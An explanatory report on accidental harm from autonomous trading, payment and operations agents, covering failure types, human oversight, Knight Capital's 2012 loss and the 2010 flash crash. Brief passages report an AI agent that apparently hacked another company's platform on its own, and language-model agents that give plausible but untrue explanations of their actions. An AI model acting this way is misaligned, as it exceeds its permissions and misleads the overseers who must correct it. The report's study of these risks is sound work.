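# Accidental harm from autonomous software agents in economic infrastructure

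## What these systems are and what counts as an accident

A software agent is a program that takes consequential actions on its own once someone has started it. Such programs trade shares, move money between accounts, reorder groceries, send drivers to passengers and keep data centres running. Some follow fixed rules a programmer wrote, while others use a model that learned its behaviour from data. A newer kind, the language-model agent, began to handle real money in 2025 and 2026. It uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a bank connection or a trading account.

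These agents all work inside economic infrastructure, the shared systems that trade, payments, freight and computing depend on. They act faster than people can check, and when one goes wrong it can harm people who had never heard of it. In the flash crash of May 2010, for example, trading programs helped drive US share prices down and back up within an hour.

### The programs at work

Order-splitting programs exist because large orders move prices. A pension fund that offers a million shares at once will push down the price it gets, so its broker's program cuts the order into thousands of pieces and sells them over the day. A common rule is to sell in proportion to market volume, such as one share for every ten that others trade. If 50,000 shares change hands in one minute, the program sells 5,000 in the next. The rule depends only on volume, so unless the designer adds a price floor, the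 program will keep selling into a collapse. Algorithmic trading is now common. It made up half of cash-market turnover on India's National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, up from 17% in 2011, according to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, a promotional article that cites exchange data.

Market-making programs offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, earning the difference. They supply much of a market's liquidity, the ability to sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. When prices move oddly, these programs usually widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdraw their offers. This protects the firms that own them but reduces liquidity just when sellers need it.

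Automatic liquidation protects lenders. Suppose a borrower pledges $150 of cryptocurrency against a $100 loan, and a program sells the pledge if its value falls below $120. The sale pushes the price down a little, which can take another borrower's pledge below its limit and trigger another sale. This is a feedback loop, in which the effect of an action triggers more of the same action.

Outside the markets, the programs do more routine work and affect more people. Payment programs pay wages and bills, and newer payment agents shop on a customer's behalf. A payment mistake becomes much worse after finality, the point at which the system that carried out the payment can no longer reverse it. Stock-ordering systems compare current stock with forecast sales and order from suppliers. Dispatch systems assign vans, drivers and routes. In data centres, programs start and stop servers, steer traffic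 around faults and push new settings to thousands of machines at once.

### How they fail, and what a language model adds

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) divides failures of machine-learning systems into three types, which fit fixed-rule programs nearly as well. A robustness failure occurs when a system receives an input unlike those it was prepared for. In one invented scenario, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data showing a glut of electricity into a public feed, and a utility's software shuts down several power plants within seconds. A specification failure occurs when the system's target leaves out something important. In the same scenario, the software later runs its turbines until they break to profit from high prices during a heatwave, because its algorithm doesn't account for wear. An assurance failure occurs when people cannot properly monitor or control the system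 while it runs. Arnold and Toner based most of their invented scenarios on real incidents.

A language-model agent takes instructions in plain language and works out the steps itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a split between "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, and "solution autonomy", which the agent has. The agent can revise its plan as information comes in, recruit other AI systems as assistants, and make payments directly. An order-splitting program, by contrast, can sell too fast but cannot choose a different action, such as closing the account.

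Language-model agents can fail in new ways. A conventional program would reject the instruction "sell whatever we don't need before Friday" as invalid input, but a language-model agent will interpret it, possibly wrongly, and may then carry out every later step competently. Reed and colleagues add that an agent can confuse correlation with cause, that its behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate, and that its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to spot. Failures are also harder to investigate. An engineer can look up which rule fired in a fixed-rule program, whereas a language model asked to explain its action will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true.

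Jonathan Hall, the outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a November 2026 speech that the underlying problem is rather old, because people have always delegated to agents whose aims may diverge from theirs. In his view, governance, transparency and accountability remain the answer, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. Reed and colleagues think the comparison with employees fails because a language-model agent does not reach decisions the way a person does and is harder to predict. Hall seems right about who should answer for the damage, but a thousand copies of an agent can make the same bad transfer in the same minute, whereas a clerk makes one at a time. This is an example of correlated behaviour, in which many agents act alike at the same time because they share models, data or rules.

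### Accident, misuse, attack and plain bad luck

An accident is harm that neither the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) nor an attacker intended. Some cases are hard to classify.

Misuse means running an agent for a purpose the user knows to be harmful or forbidden, such as posting fake orders to mislead other traders. If a trader breaks a rule by switching off a position limit that keeps blocking profitable orders, and the trader's program then runs up a huge loss, the loss is still an accident, though a negligent one, because the trader did not intend it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) separately labels accidental, negligent, innocuous and malicious cases.

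In an attack, someone sets out to do harm by breaking into a system or feeding it false data. A break-in that nobody ordered may look the same to the victim, but it is an accident if no person intended the harm. Reed and colleagues point to a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself.

An ordinary business loss comes from a risk the operator chose to take, as when a fund's program buys shares without any malfunction and the shares fall. A workable test for an accident is whether the operator would have stopped the action if shown it beforehand, knowing only what anyone knew at the time. Suppose a supermarket's ordering program treats one week of promotional sales as lasting demand and orders a warehouse full of yoghurt. Even though the formula worked as written, the order was an accident if an experienced buyer would have stopped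 it, and an ordinary loss if the buyer would have made the same forecast.

Accidents probably outnumber deliberate harm in the public record. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight, including two in which the only "malicious" party was the software. The count dates from 2021 and covers AI of every kind, and successful fraudsters have good reason to hide what they did, so it cannot show how often harm in trading or payments is deliberate.

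### Three forms of human control

Under per-action approval, nothing the agent proposes happens until a person agrees to it. This can stop any error before it takes effect, provided the person checks each proposal. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will approve what the system suggests without exercising judgment. The risk grows with the number of proposals. A clerk who spends thirty seconds on each payment can review 120 an hour, but if an agent proposes a thousand an hour, the clerk has less than four seconds for each.

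Under supervision with power to stop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it, ideally with a kill switch, a control that immediately stops the agent and cancels its outstanding actions. The key measure is time to correction, the time from the start of a failure until someone has noticed it, understood it and stopped it. An agent placing 100 orders a second will place 12,000 during a two-minute reaction. Having people on watch is little guarantee against accidents. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft while crews were supervising them.

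Many organisations seem able to stop their agents quickly but don't monitor most of them live, so they may not notice a failure in time to act. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, but only 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. The leaders were reporting on their own organisations, so the true figures are unlikely to be better.

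In the remaining form, no one can intervene in time, because the agent can finish the harmful act before a person could react. Some operators choose this openly, since a market-making program that waited for permission would be useless. Others don't notice that their nominal supervisor is too slow to intervene. Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone stops it. When no person can step in, only the system's built-in limits restrict its damage potential.

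Real systems mix these forms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), treats autonomy as a spectrum. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to an agent's authority and potential impact, and does not require human approval of every action. That seems sensible, because requiring approval for every five-dollar purchase mostly trains people to approve without checking.

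### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine two properties. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways operators did not plan and cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it also has enough slack for people to sort out problems. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults can combine faster than operators can make sense of them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, though they can be very rare.

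Financial markets are a clear example of economic infrastructure in which autonomous software agents interact. Different firms separately design the programs that split large orders, make markets and liquidate positions, yet each program reacts to price changes caused by the others, often within milliseconds. A payroll run can also go wrong quickly, but an accountant can trace what happened more easily than in a market.

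Perrow also thought the obvious fixes work against each other. In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary of his theory, decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising it does the reverse. A firm that splits one trading system into ten independent ones limits how far a fault can spread, but it then has ten systems whose interactions nobody has mapped.

Other researchers replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous technology for years with hardly a serious accident. The organisational theorist Karl Weick listed their common features, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture that rewards people for spotting trouble. These organisations also appear to escape Perrow's dilemma, because central leaders set the goals and the culture while the people closest to a problem make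 the decisions.

Both camps may be right about different periods. Williams and Yampolskiy relay an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that a good organisation stays safe while it keeps its habits, but that a long safe record leads people to take shortcuts. Daily practice drifts from the written procedure until a sudden emergency requires the old discipline, which people have by then lost. Shrivastava and colleagues also argue, in response to Perrow, that if an accident is due long after the system's retirement, its "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

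The high-reliability reply is convincing for one firm running its own program but much weaker for a market. Unlike an aircraft carrier, which has one captain and a crew that trains together, a market has hundreds of firms with no common culture and no one in command. Even inside a single firm, Reed and colleagues note, no one party in the chain that builds, adapts and uses an AI system has a complete picture of it. An alert operator also cannot help with a failure that is over in two seconds, so the care has to go into testing and limits beforehand. Gong (2026) takes a position close to Perrow's in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, arguing that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, couple and govern them. However, Gong's model is conceptual, and the paper's exploratory data do not validate it.

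### How far deployment has gone

By late 2026 language-model agents were common in finance but had little authority at regulated firms. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. The committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole, saw little evidence of advanced AI in lending decisions, insurance underwriting or core trading. A key reason was that firms found it too unpredictable and too hard to interpret for the gains to justify the risk. The committee thought risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that a firm's own caution might not be enough, because the firm keeps the gains from its trading agent while a more volatile market harms others too.

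The best official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and executed, and 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The sample is small, and the figures describe only the firms that took part.

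The practice of large trading houses is consistent with this. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Professional traders told Risk.net in November that agentic trading was "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in saying this because their jobs depend on it, but their employers act as if they agree.

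Other surveys give much higher numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. That comes to about 58% of all firms, against the official 2%. In EY's survey, which reaches well beyond finance, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions. Most of the gap is probably because "autonomy" can mean anything from drafting an email unprompted to moving client money. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating banks' claims of adoption with caution because there is no clear definition. The narrower British question, about executing trades and initiating payments, is the one relevant to accidents.

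Official figures help least with retail trading. Over the year to April 2026, major exchanges and trading platforms began to offer agents that carry out multi-step strategies without continual prompting, according to Observer's *The Personality Problem at the Heart of A.I. Trading* (2026), an opinion piece that gives no count of users. Some people build their own. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded anything describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that connects to three exchanges and bets on prediction markets around the clock, unsupervised. The hydrologist complains that regulators survey regulated firms, so their figures leave out hobbyists. This gap in the data is real, but one anecdote cannot show how many such people there are, and their combined stakes may be trivial.

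The Financial Policy Committee had sharpened its tone by November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and liquidity pressures as its use spreads through payments, trading and investment services, and examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information at once.

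## How one faulty program does damage before anyone stops it

A faulty program can ruin a firm on its own. The damage depends on what the program does, how fast it acts, and how long people take to stop it.

### Damage potential as a formula

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines the inherent hazard of a task as the harm that could follow if the system did the task wrongly. The hazard depends on both the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track, while a toaster isn't very dangerous anywhere. Damage potential combines this hazard with time, so it grows with the system's speed and with how long a person takes to step in.

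Damage potential doesn't take into account how likely a failure is. A program that fails once in twenty years can still have an enormous damage potential, which its owner can't judge from its good record. Scharre also warns against counting a person as a safeguard just because they have a control within reach. Someone who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control", though the same wheel is useful in a slow car with an attentive driver. Supervisors can limit how many errors follow the first one, even though they often can't prevent it.

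For programs that handle money, a rough formula captures most of this:

Loss ≈ min(r × T, C) − R

Here r is the loss rate, the money the failing program loses per minute. T is the time to correction, the minutes from the first error to the stop. C is the cap, the most the program can commit before a built-in limit blocks it, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. R is the amount the operator recovers afterwards, for example by reversing payments.

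Suppose a payroll program starts sending wrong transfers of $1,000, sixty a minute, so the firm loses $60,000 a minute. Staff take five minutes to notice, ten to find the cause and one to shut the program down. The loss over those 16 minutes is $960,000. If the bank blocks the program once it has sent $200,000 in a day, the loss falls to $200,000, even if no one has noticed the fault by then. If the firm then recovers $50,000, its final loss is $150,000.

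### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with unintended orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

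The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of its functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but had left it on the live servers. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded for each customer order and halted the function once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router, so nothing in Power Peg would make it stop anymore. Knight didn't test the function again after the move.

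In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which function the router runs. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

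Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the router and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it caused any losses. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

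When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending new orders to the market for each customer order, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in an internal account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce. It also lagged under heavy volume, so its figures were wrong.

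Knight left the router connected to the market while its engineers searched for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected it on its first morning in use. This left Power Peg active on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it there. The SEC notes that Knight had no procedure to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

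In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

Knight's trades also affected other traders, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have had and some better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to the Associated Press (2012).

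The accident needed several separate decisions spread over nine years: leaving Power Peg, a retired trading function, in place, moving the counter without a retest, reusing the flag and sending a single technician to install the update. Simpler versions of the story are common. *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017) attributes the loss to "one line of code" and to testing software that ran by mistake, but the SEC's findings support neither claim.

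The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident, which seems to support the view that good management prevents accidents. Scharre argues about other disasters that each fault in a chain looks preventable once someone has seen the chain. But Knight did not need to foresee this chain, because a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had gone in would have caught the Power Peg orders whatever their cause. Knight had also had an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but never asked whether it had sufficient controls against erroneous orders from any of its systems.

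### What the two loss figures count

Accounts of the accident put the loss at either $440 million or $460 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the lower figure on 2 August as its approximate pre-tax loss after closing the entire unwanted position. In October, the Associated Press reported that the company put the cost at $461.1 million, and the SEC later used "over $460 million". Both figures appear to measure the trading loss from the erroneous orders, so the later one is better, and $440 million is best read as a next-day estimate.

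Knight wrote off $143 million for its weaker brand and competitive position, which neither figure includes. The firm's total loss for the quarter was $764.3 million.

### The formula applied to Knight

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million, which would have hurt the firm but probably not threatened its survival. Since senior staff saw the positions at the open, they must have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and trying fixes that failed. Knight could have reduced the loss most by stopping the router first and looking for the cause afterwards.

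A cap on the positions would have worked even better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a working limit would have stopped the router in about one second. Knight eventually lost about seven cents on each dollar of unwanted position, and at that rate a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000.

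That figure needs two qualifications. A limit has to count orders that are already on their way to the market, which Knight's position limits did not. At this speed, a control that reacted one second late would have let through another $2.5 million. Losses can also exceed a position limit. Anyone who sells $2 million of a share short at $3.50 and has to buy it back at $14 loses $6 million.

Cancelling trades afterwards did little to help Knight. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to the trading-industry magazine The Trade.

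The loss rate is the weak point in this arithmetic, because much of Knight's loss probably arose after the router had stopped. During the 45 minutes it ran, Knight acquired positions whose cost depended on the prices at which it could later get rid of them. A program that buys heavily pushes the price up and so overpays. When it stops, the price tends to fall back, and the owner must then sell a very large block of shares into the falling market. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, use a common shorthand when they write that the orders led to "a loss of more than $460 million in only 45 minutes". The SEC's order does not split the loss between the 45 minutes and the aftermath, so the exact share is uncertain.

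A better calculation for trading programs therefore has two steps. The pace of trading multiplied by the time to correction gives the size of the position, and that position multiplied by the cost per dollar of closing it gives the loss. Knight's positions came to $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, and closing them cost the seven cents per dollar already mentioned.

At the average pace, Knight would have held about $296 million after two minutes, and a smaller position usually costs less per dollar to sell because it moves prices less. If the cost per dollar rose in proportion to the position, the loss would grow with the square of the time, and a two-minute stop would have cost about $0.9 million instead of the earlier estimate of $20 million. Real markets don't follow this rule exactly, but it suggests that the last minutes of a runaway trading program cost far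 more than the first ones. The botched fix, which spread the fault to more servers, would have widened the gap.

The formula also leaves out the effects of a loss that is large compared with the firm. In a notice about its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that the trading loss had depleted its capital and then caused customers and trading partners to lose confidence. The resulting shortage of cash threatened its ability to keep operating. Within a week, investors put in $400 million in exchange for about 73% of the company's shares. The next year Knight agreed to pay $12 million in an enforcement action by the SEC (2013), which described it as the first under its rule on controls for firms with direct market access.

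### Adding the chance of failure

The loss formula applies only once a failure is under way. To decide whether to let an agent do a job at all, an operator also needs to know how likely a failure is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) offers a way to combine this likelihood with the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

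They borrow from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money it would then lose and the amount outstanding at that point. The version for software agents is:

Expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If each step an agent takes has a small chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in n steps between human reviews is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 0.1%, this probability is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly describe this growth as faster than proportional, but doubling the number of steps can at most double the probability.

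Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, the share of the harm that nobody undoes. Here ψ (psi) is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. Blast radius is how far the action can reach, counted in accounts, records, systems or dollars. It should include what the agent could reach with permissions it rarely uses, because a failure may lead the agent to use them.

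Suppose an agent pays invoices from an account holding $50,000 and makes 100 payments between reviews. Each payment has a 0.1% chance (h) of being a harmful action that empties the account, so the chance of this happening between reviews is about 9.5%. If staff detect 80% of such errors in time and reverse 75% of those they detect, the share reversed (ψ) is 0.6 and the severity is 0.4. Expected harm is then 0.095 × 0.4 × $50,000, or about $1,900. If payments cannot be reversed once sent, ψ is zero whatever the detection rate, and expected harm rises to about $4,800.

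Multiplying three averages like this can badly understate the danger, because the conditions that raise one factor tend to raise the others. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a shared trigger made harmful actions more likely, harder to repair and wider in reach. The true expected loss per session was $1,775, while multiplying the averages gave only $838. The simulation's numbers are invented and its trigger is an attacker, but the Knight accident showed the same pattern without an attacker. The flood of orders that caused the loss also slowed the tool that staff were using to understand it.

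### Why detection may not help against irreversible actions

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of detection or repair can bring the risk from irreversible actions below a fixed floor. If that floor is higher than the operator will accept, only prevention works: the agent must be made unable to take the action, for instance by withholding a permission.

The paper uses a standard measure of extreme risk, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. In its example, the operator will accept an average of $2,500, but the agent mistakenly makes an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of sessions. These sessions make up about 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 59% of $50,000, or close to $30,000. Even if better review and easier reversal eliminated all other losses, this minimum would remain. In the paper's simulation, where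 the typical bad transfer was larger than $50,000, the average was about $148,000.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The total harm is a simple sum of separate harms, each reduced by the controls that apply to it.
- More review or easier reversal steadily shrinks the recoverable harms towards zero.
- Review and reversal have no effect at all on the irreversible action. Only prevention reduces it, and each occurrence costs at least a fixed amount ($50,000 here).
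- The operator judges risk by the average of the worst cases, across a limited list of adverse scenarios.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that review has no effect on the irreversible action, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption is true by definition for detection after the fact, because noticing a final payment does not reverse it, but it is not generally true when a person checks a payment before it is sent. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, writing that if review can block the action with some probability, the floor falls accordingly and prevention becomes partly replaceable. In their example, though, a reviewer who blocked 90% of the bad transfers would still leave an average loss of about $14,800 in the worst 1% of sessions. Getting below $2,500 would require blocking about 98%, which people who approve hundreds of proposals an hour are unlikely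 to manage.

The paper also claims that capital, the money a bank holds against losses, is no use against irreversible harm. This is convincing for leaked customer records but much less so for money, because a payer may be able to afford the loss even when the payment system treats the payment as final. Nearly all of Knight's trades stood, yet $400 million of new capital kept the firm in business.

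A fast stop can still limit the damage when individual actions are irreversible. The result treats a disaster as something that one action can cause, but Knight's loss built up from 4 million small trades. Stopping the router after two minutes would have prevented the other 43 minutes of trading, even though it could not have undone any earlier trade. A fast stop would not help if an agent could send the firm's entire cash balance in one transfer, because the transfer would be complete before anyone noticed.

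## How trading programs drive each other into a crash

A market can crash even when every program in it works as its designer intended, unlike the program that started Knight's accident. A price fall triggers automatic selling just as market-making programs withdraw, so each further sale moves the price more and triggers more selling.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose each 1% fall in a price triggers sales that push the price down by a further g%. An initial fall of x then causes a second fall of gx, which causes a third of g²x, and so on. If all the falls are measured against the starting price and g is below 1, they add up to:

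Total fall = x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

If the initial fall is 1%, the total fall is 2% when g is 0.5 and 10% when g is 0.9. The same bad news causes a fall five times as large in the second market, although the first round of extra selling looks fairly similar in both (0.5% against 0.9%).

The total climbs steeply as g approaches 1, reaching 20% at 0.95 and 50% at 0.98. When g is 1, every round is as large as the one before, and when g is above 1, each round is larger. In both cases the total has no limit, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out, bargain hunters arrive or the exchange halts trading.

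g depends on how much selling a 1% fall triggers and how far that selling moves the price. If a 1% fall triggers $50 million of sales, and it takes $100 million of sales to move the price 1%, g is 0.5. If half the buyers then withdraw, and $50 million becomes enough to move the price 1%, g rises to 1 even though nobody has changed a selling rule.

The time people have to step in also depends on how fast the rounds are. With g at 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to complete 90% of the total fall. That is most of a day if each round takes an hour, but only about two seconds if each takes a tenth of a second.

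In real markets, g varies. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. If these orders cluster just below a round number, g may be low until the price reaches that number and then jump. This makes it hard to predict from a calm day how a market will behave when prices fall sharply.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading.

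Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buy-side liquidity in the E-mini had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning. If the effect of each sale on the price is inversely proportional to this liquidity, the decline alone would have more than doubled g, for example from a comfortable 0.4 to 0.9.

At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the official summary, quotes a *New York Times* article in which officials identified the firm as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The firm had needed more than five hours to sell the first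 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale, when it combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding large positions, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them back and forth. The sell program counted all of this as volume and sold faster. Every 1,000 contracts that the high-frequency traders passed among themselves added about 90 to its sales target for the next minute, even though no buyer had appeared who would hold them.

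The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

The rapid passing of contracts peaked at 2:45:13. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The CFTC and SEC called this a "hot-potato" effect. Buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

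In the last moments, the sale of 1,100 contracts pushed the E-mini down 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, Craig Donohue, chief executive of the exchange operator CME Group, told regulators that June (*Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, 2010). The 1,100 contracts equaled only about 11 seconds of ordinary trading, based on the average of about 99 contracts a second over the three previous days reported in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Stop orders caused the last 6 points of the fall, in 5 milliseconds.

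The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it does when a chain of stop orders would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The E-mini reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The sell program continued until about 2:51 and sold its remaining contracts as prices rose.

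Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause if prices moved too far, so staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. The staff worried that the prices were false, that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with unwanted positions, or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number left the market.

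Meanwhile, brokers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, and falling prices triggered more stop-loss orders. For some orders, the only quotes left were placeholders, which market makers post at absurd prices because they must quote at all times. Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

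The crash required no malfunction. The sell program followed its volume target, the fast traders kept their positions small, and the automatic pauses protected the firms that used them.

### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC say the chain began with the sell program, in a market already short of buyers. The day after their report, CME Group (2010) objected that the seller had traded legitimately and in line with market practice. The seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and it sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, it made less than 5% of all sales.

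These figures are consistent with the official account, in which the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low and the other 40,000 afterwards. But they compare the program's sales with total volume, which the fast traders had inflated by repeatedly trading the same contracts. A better comparison is with the trades of investors who meant to keep their new positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than the buyers bought.

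This subtraction can't show what would have happened without the program, because some of the other traders bought or sold in response to the falling price. Still, it makes the program look much more important than the 1.3% figure does. CME Group's 5% figure shows that most of the selling in the steepest part of the fall came from other traders, as expected in a feedback loop. CME Group also had an interest in the answer, because it ran the market where the crash began.

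It is harder to settle how much blame the high-frequency traders deserve. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts involved. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and identified those that traded heavily but held little, classing the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' positions with changes in the price. The relationship was almost the same during the fall as on the three days before, whereas for slower market makers it changed significantly.

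This counts against the idea that the fast traders panicked or switched to a more destructive strategy. They could still have made the crash worse, because a strategy that is harmless while other buyers are around can do harm once they leave. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, far too little to absorb a gap of 30,000 between long-term sellers and buyers. They also tended to use up the last buy orders at a price just before it fell. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of the sales that hit waiting buy orders, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop.

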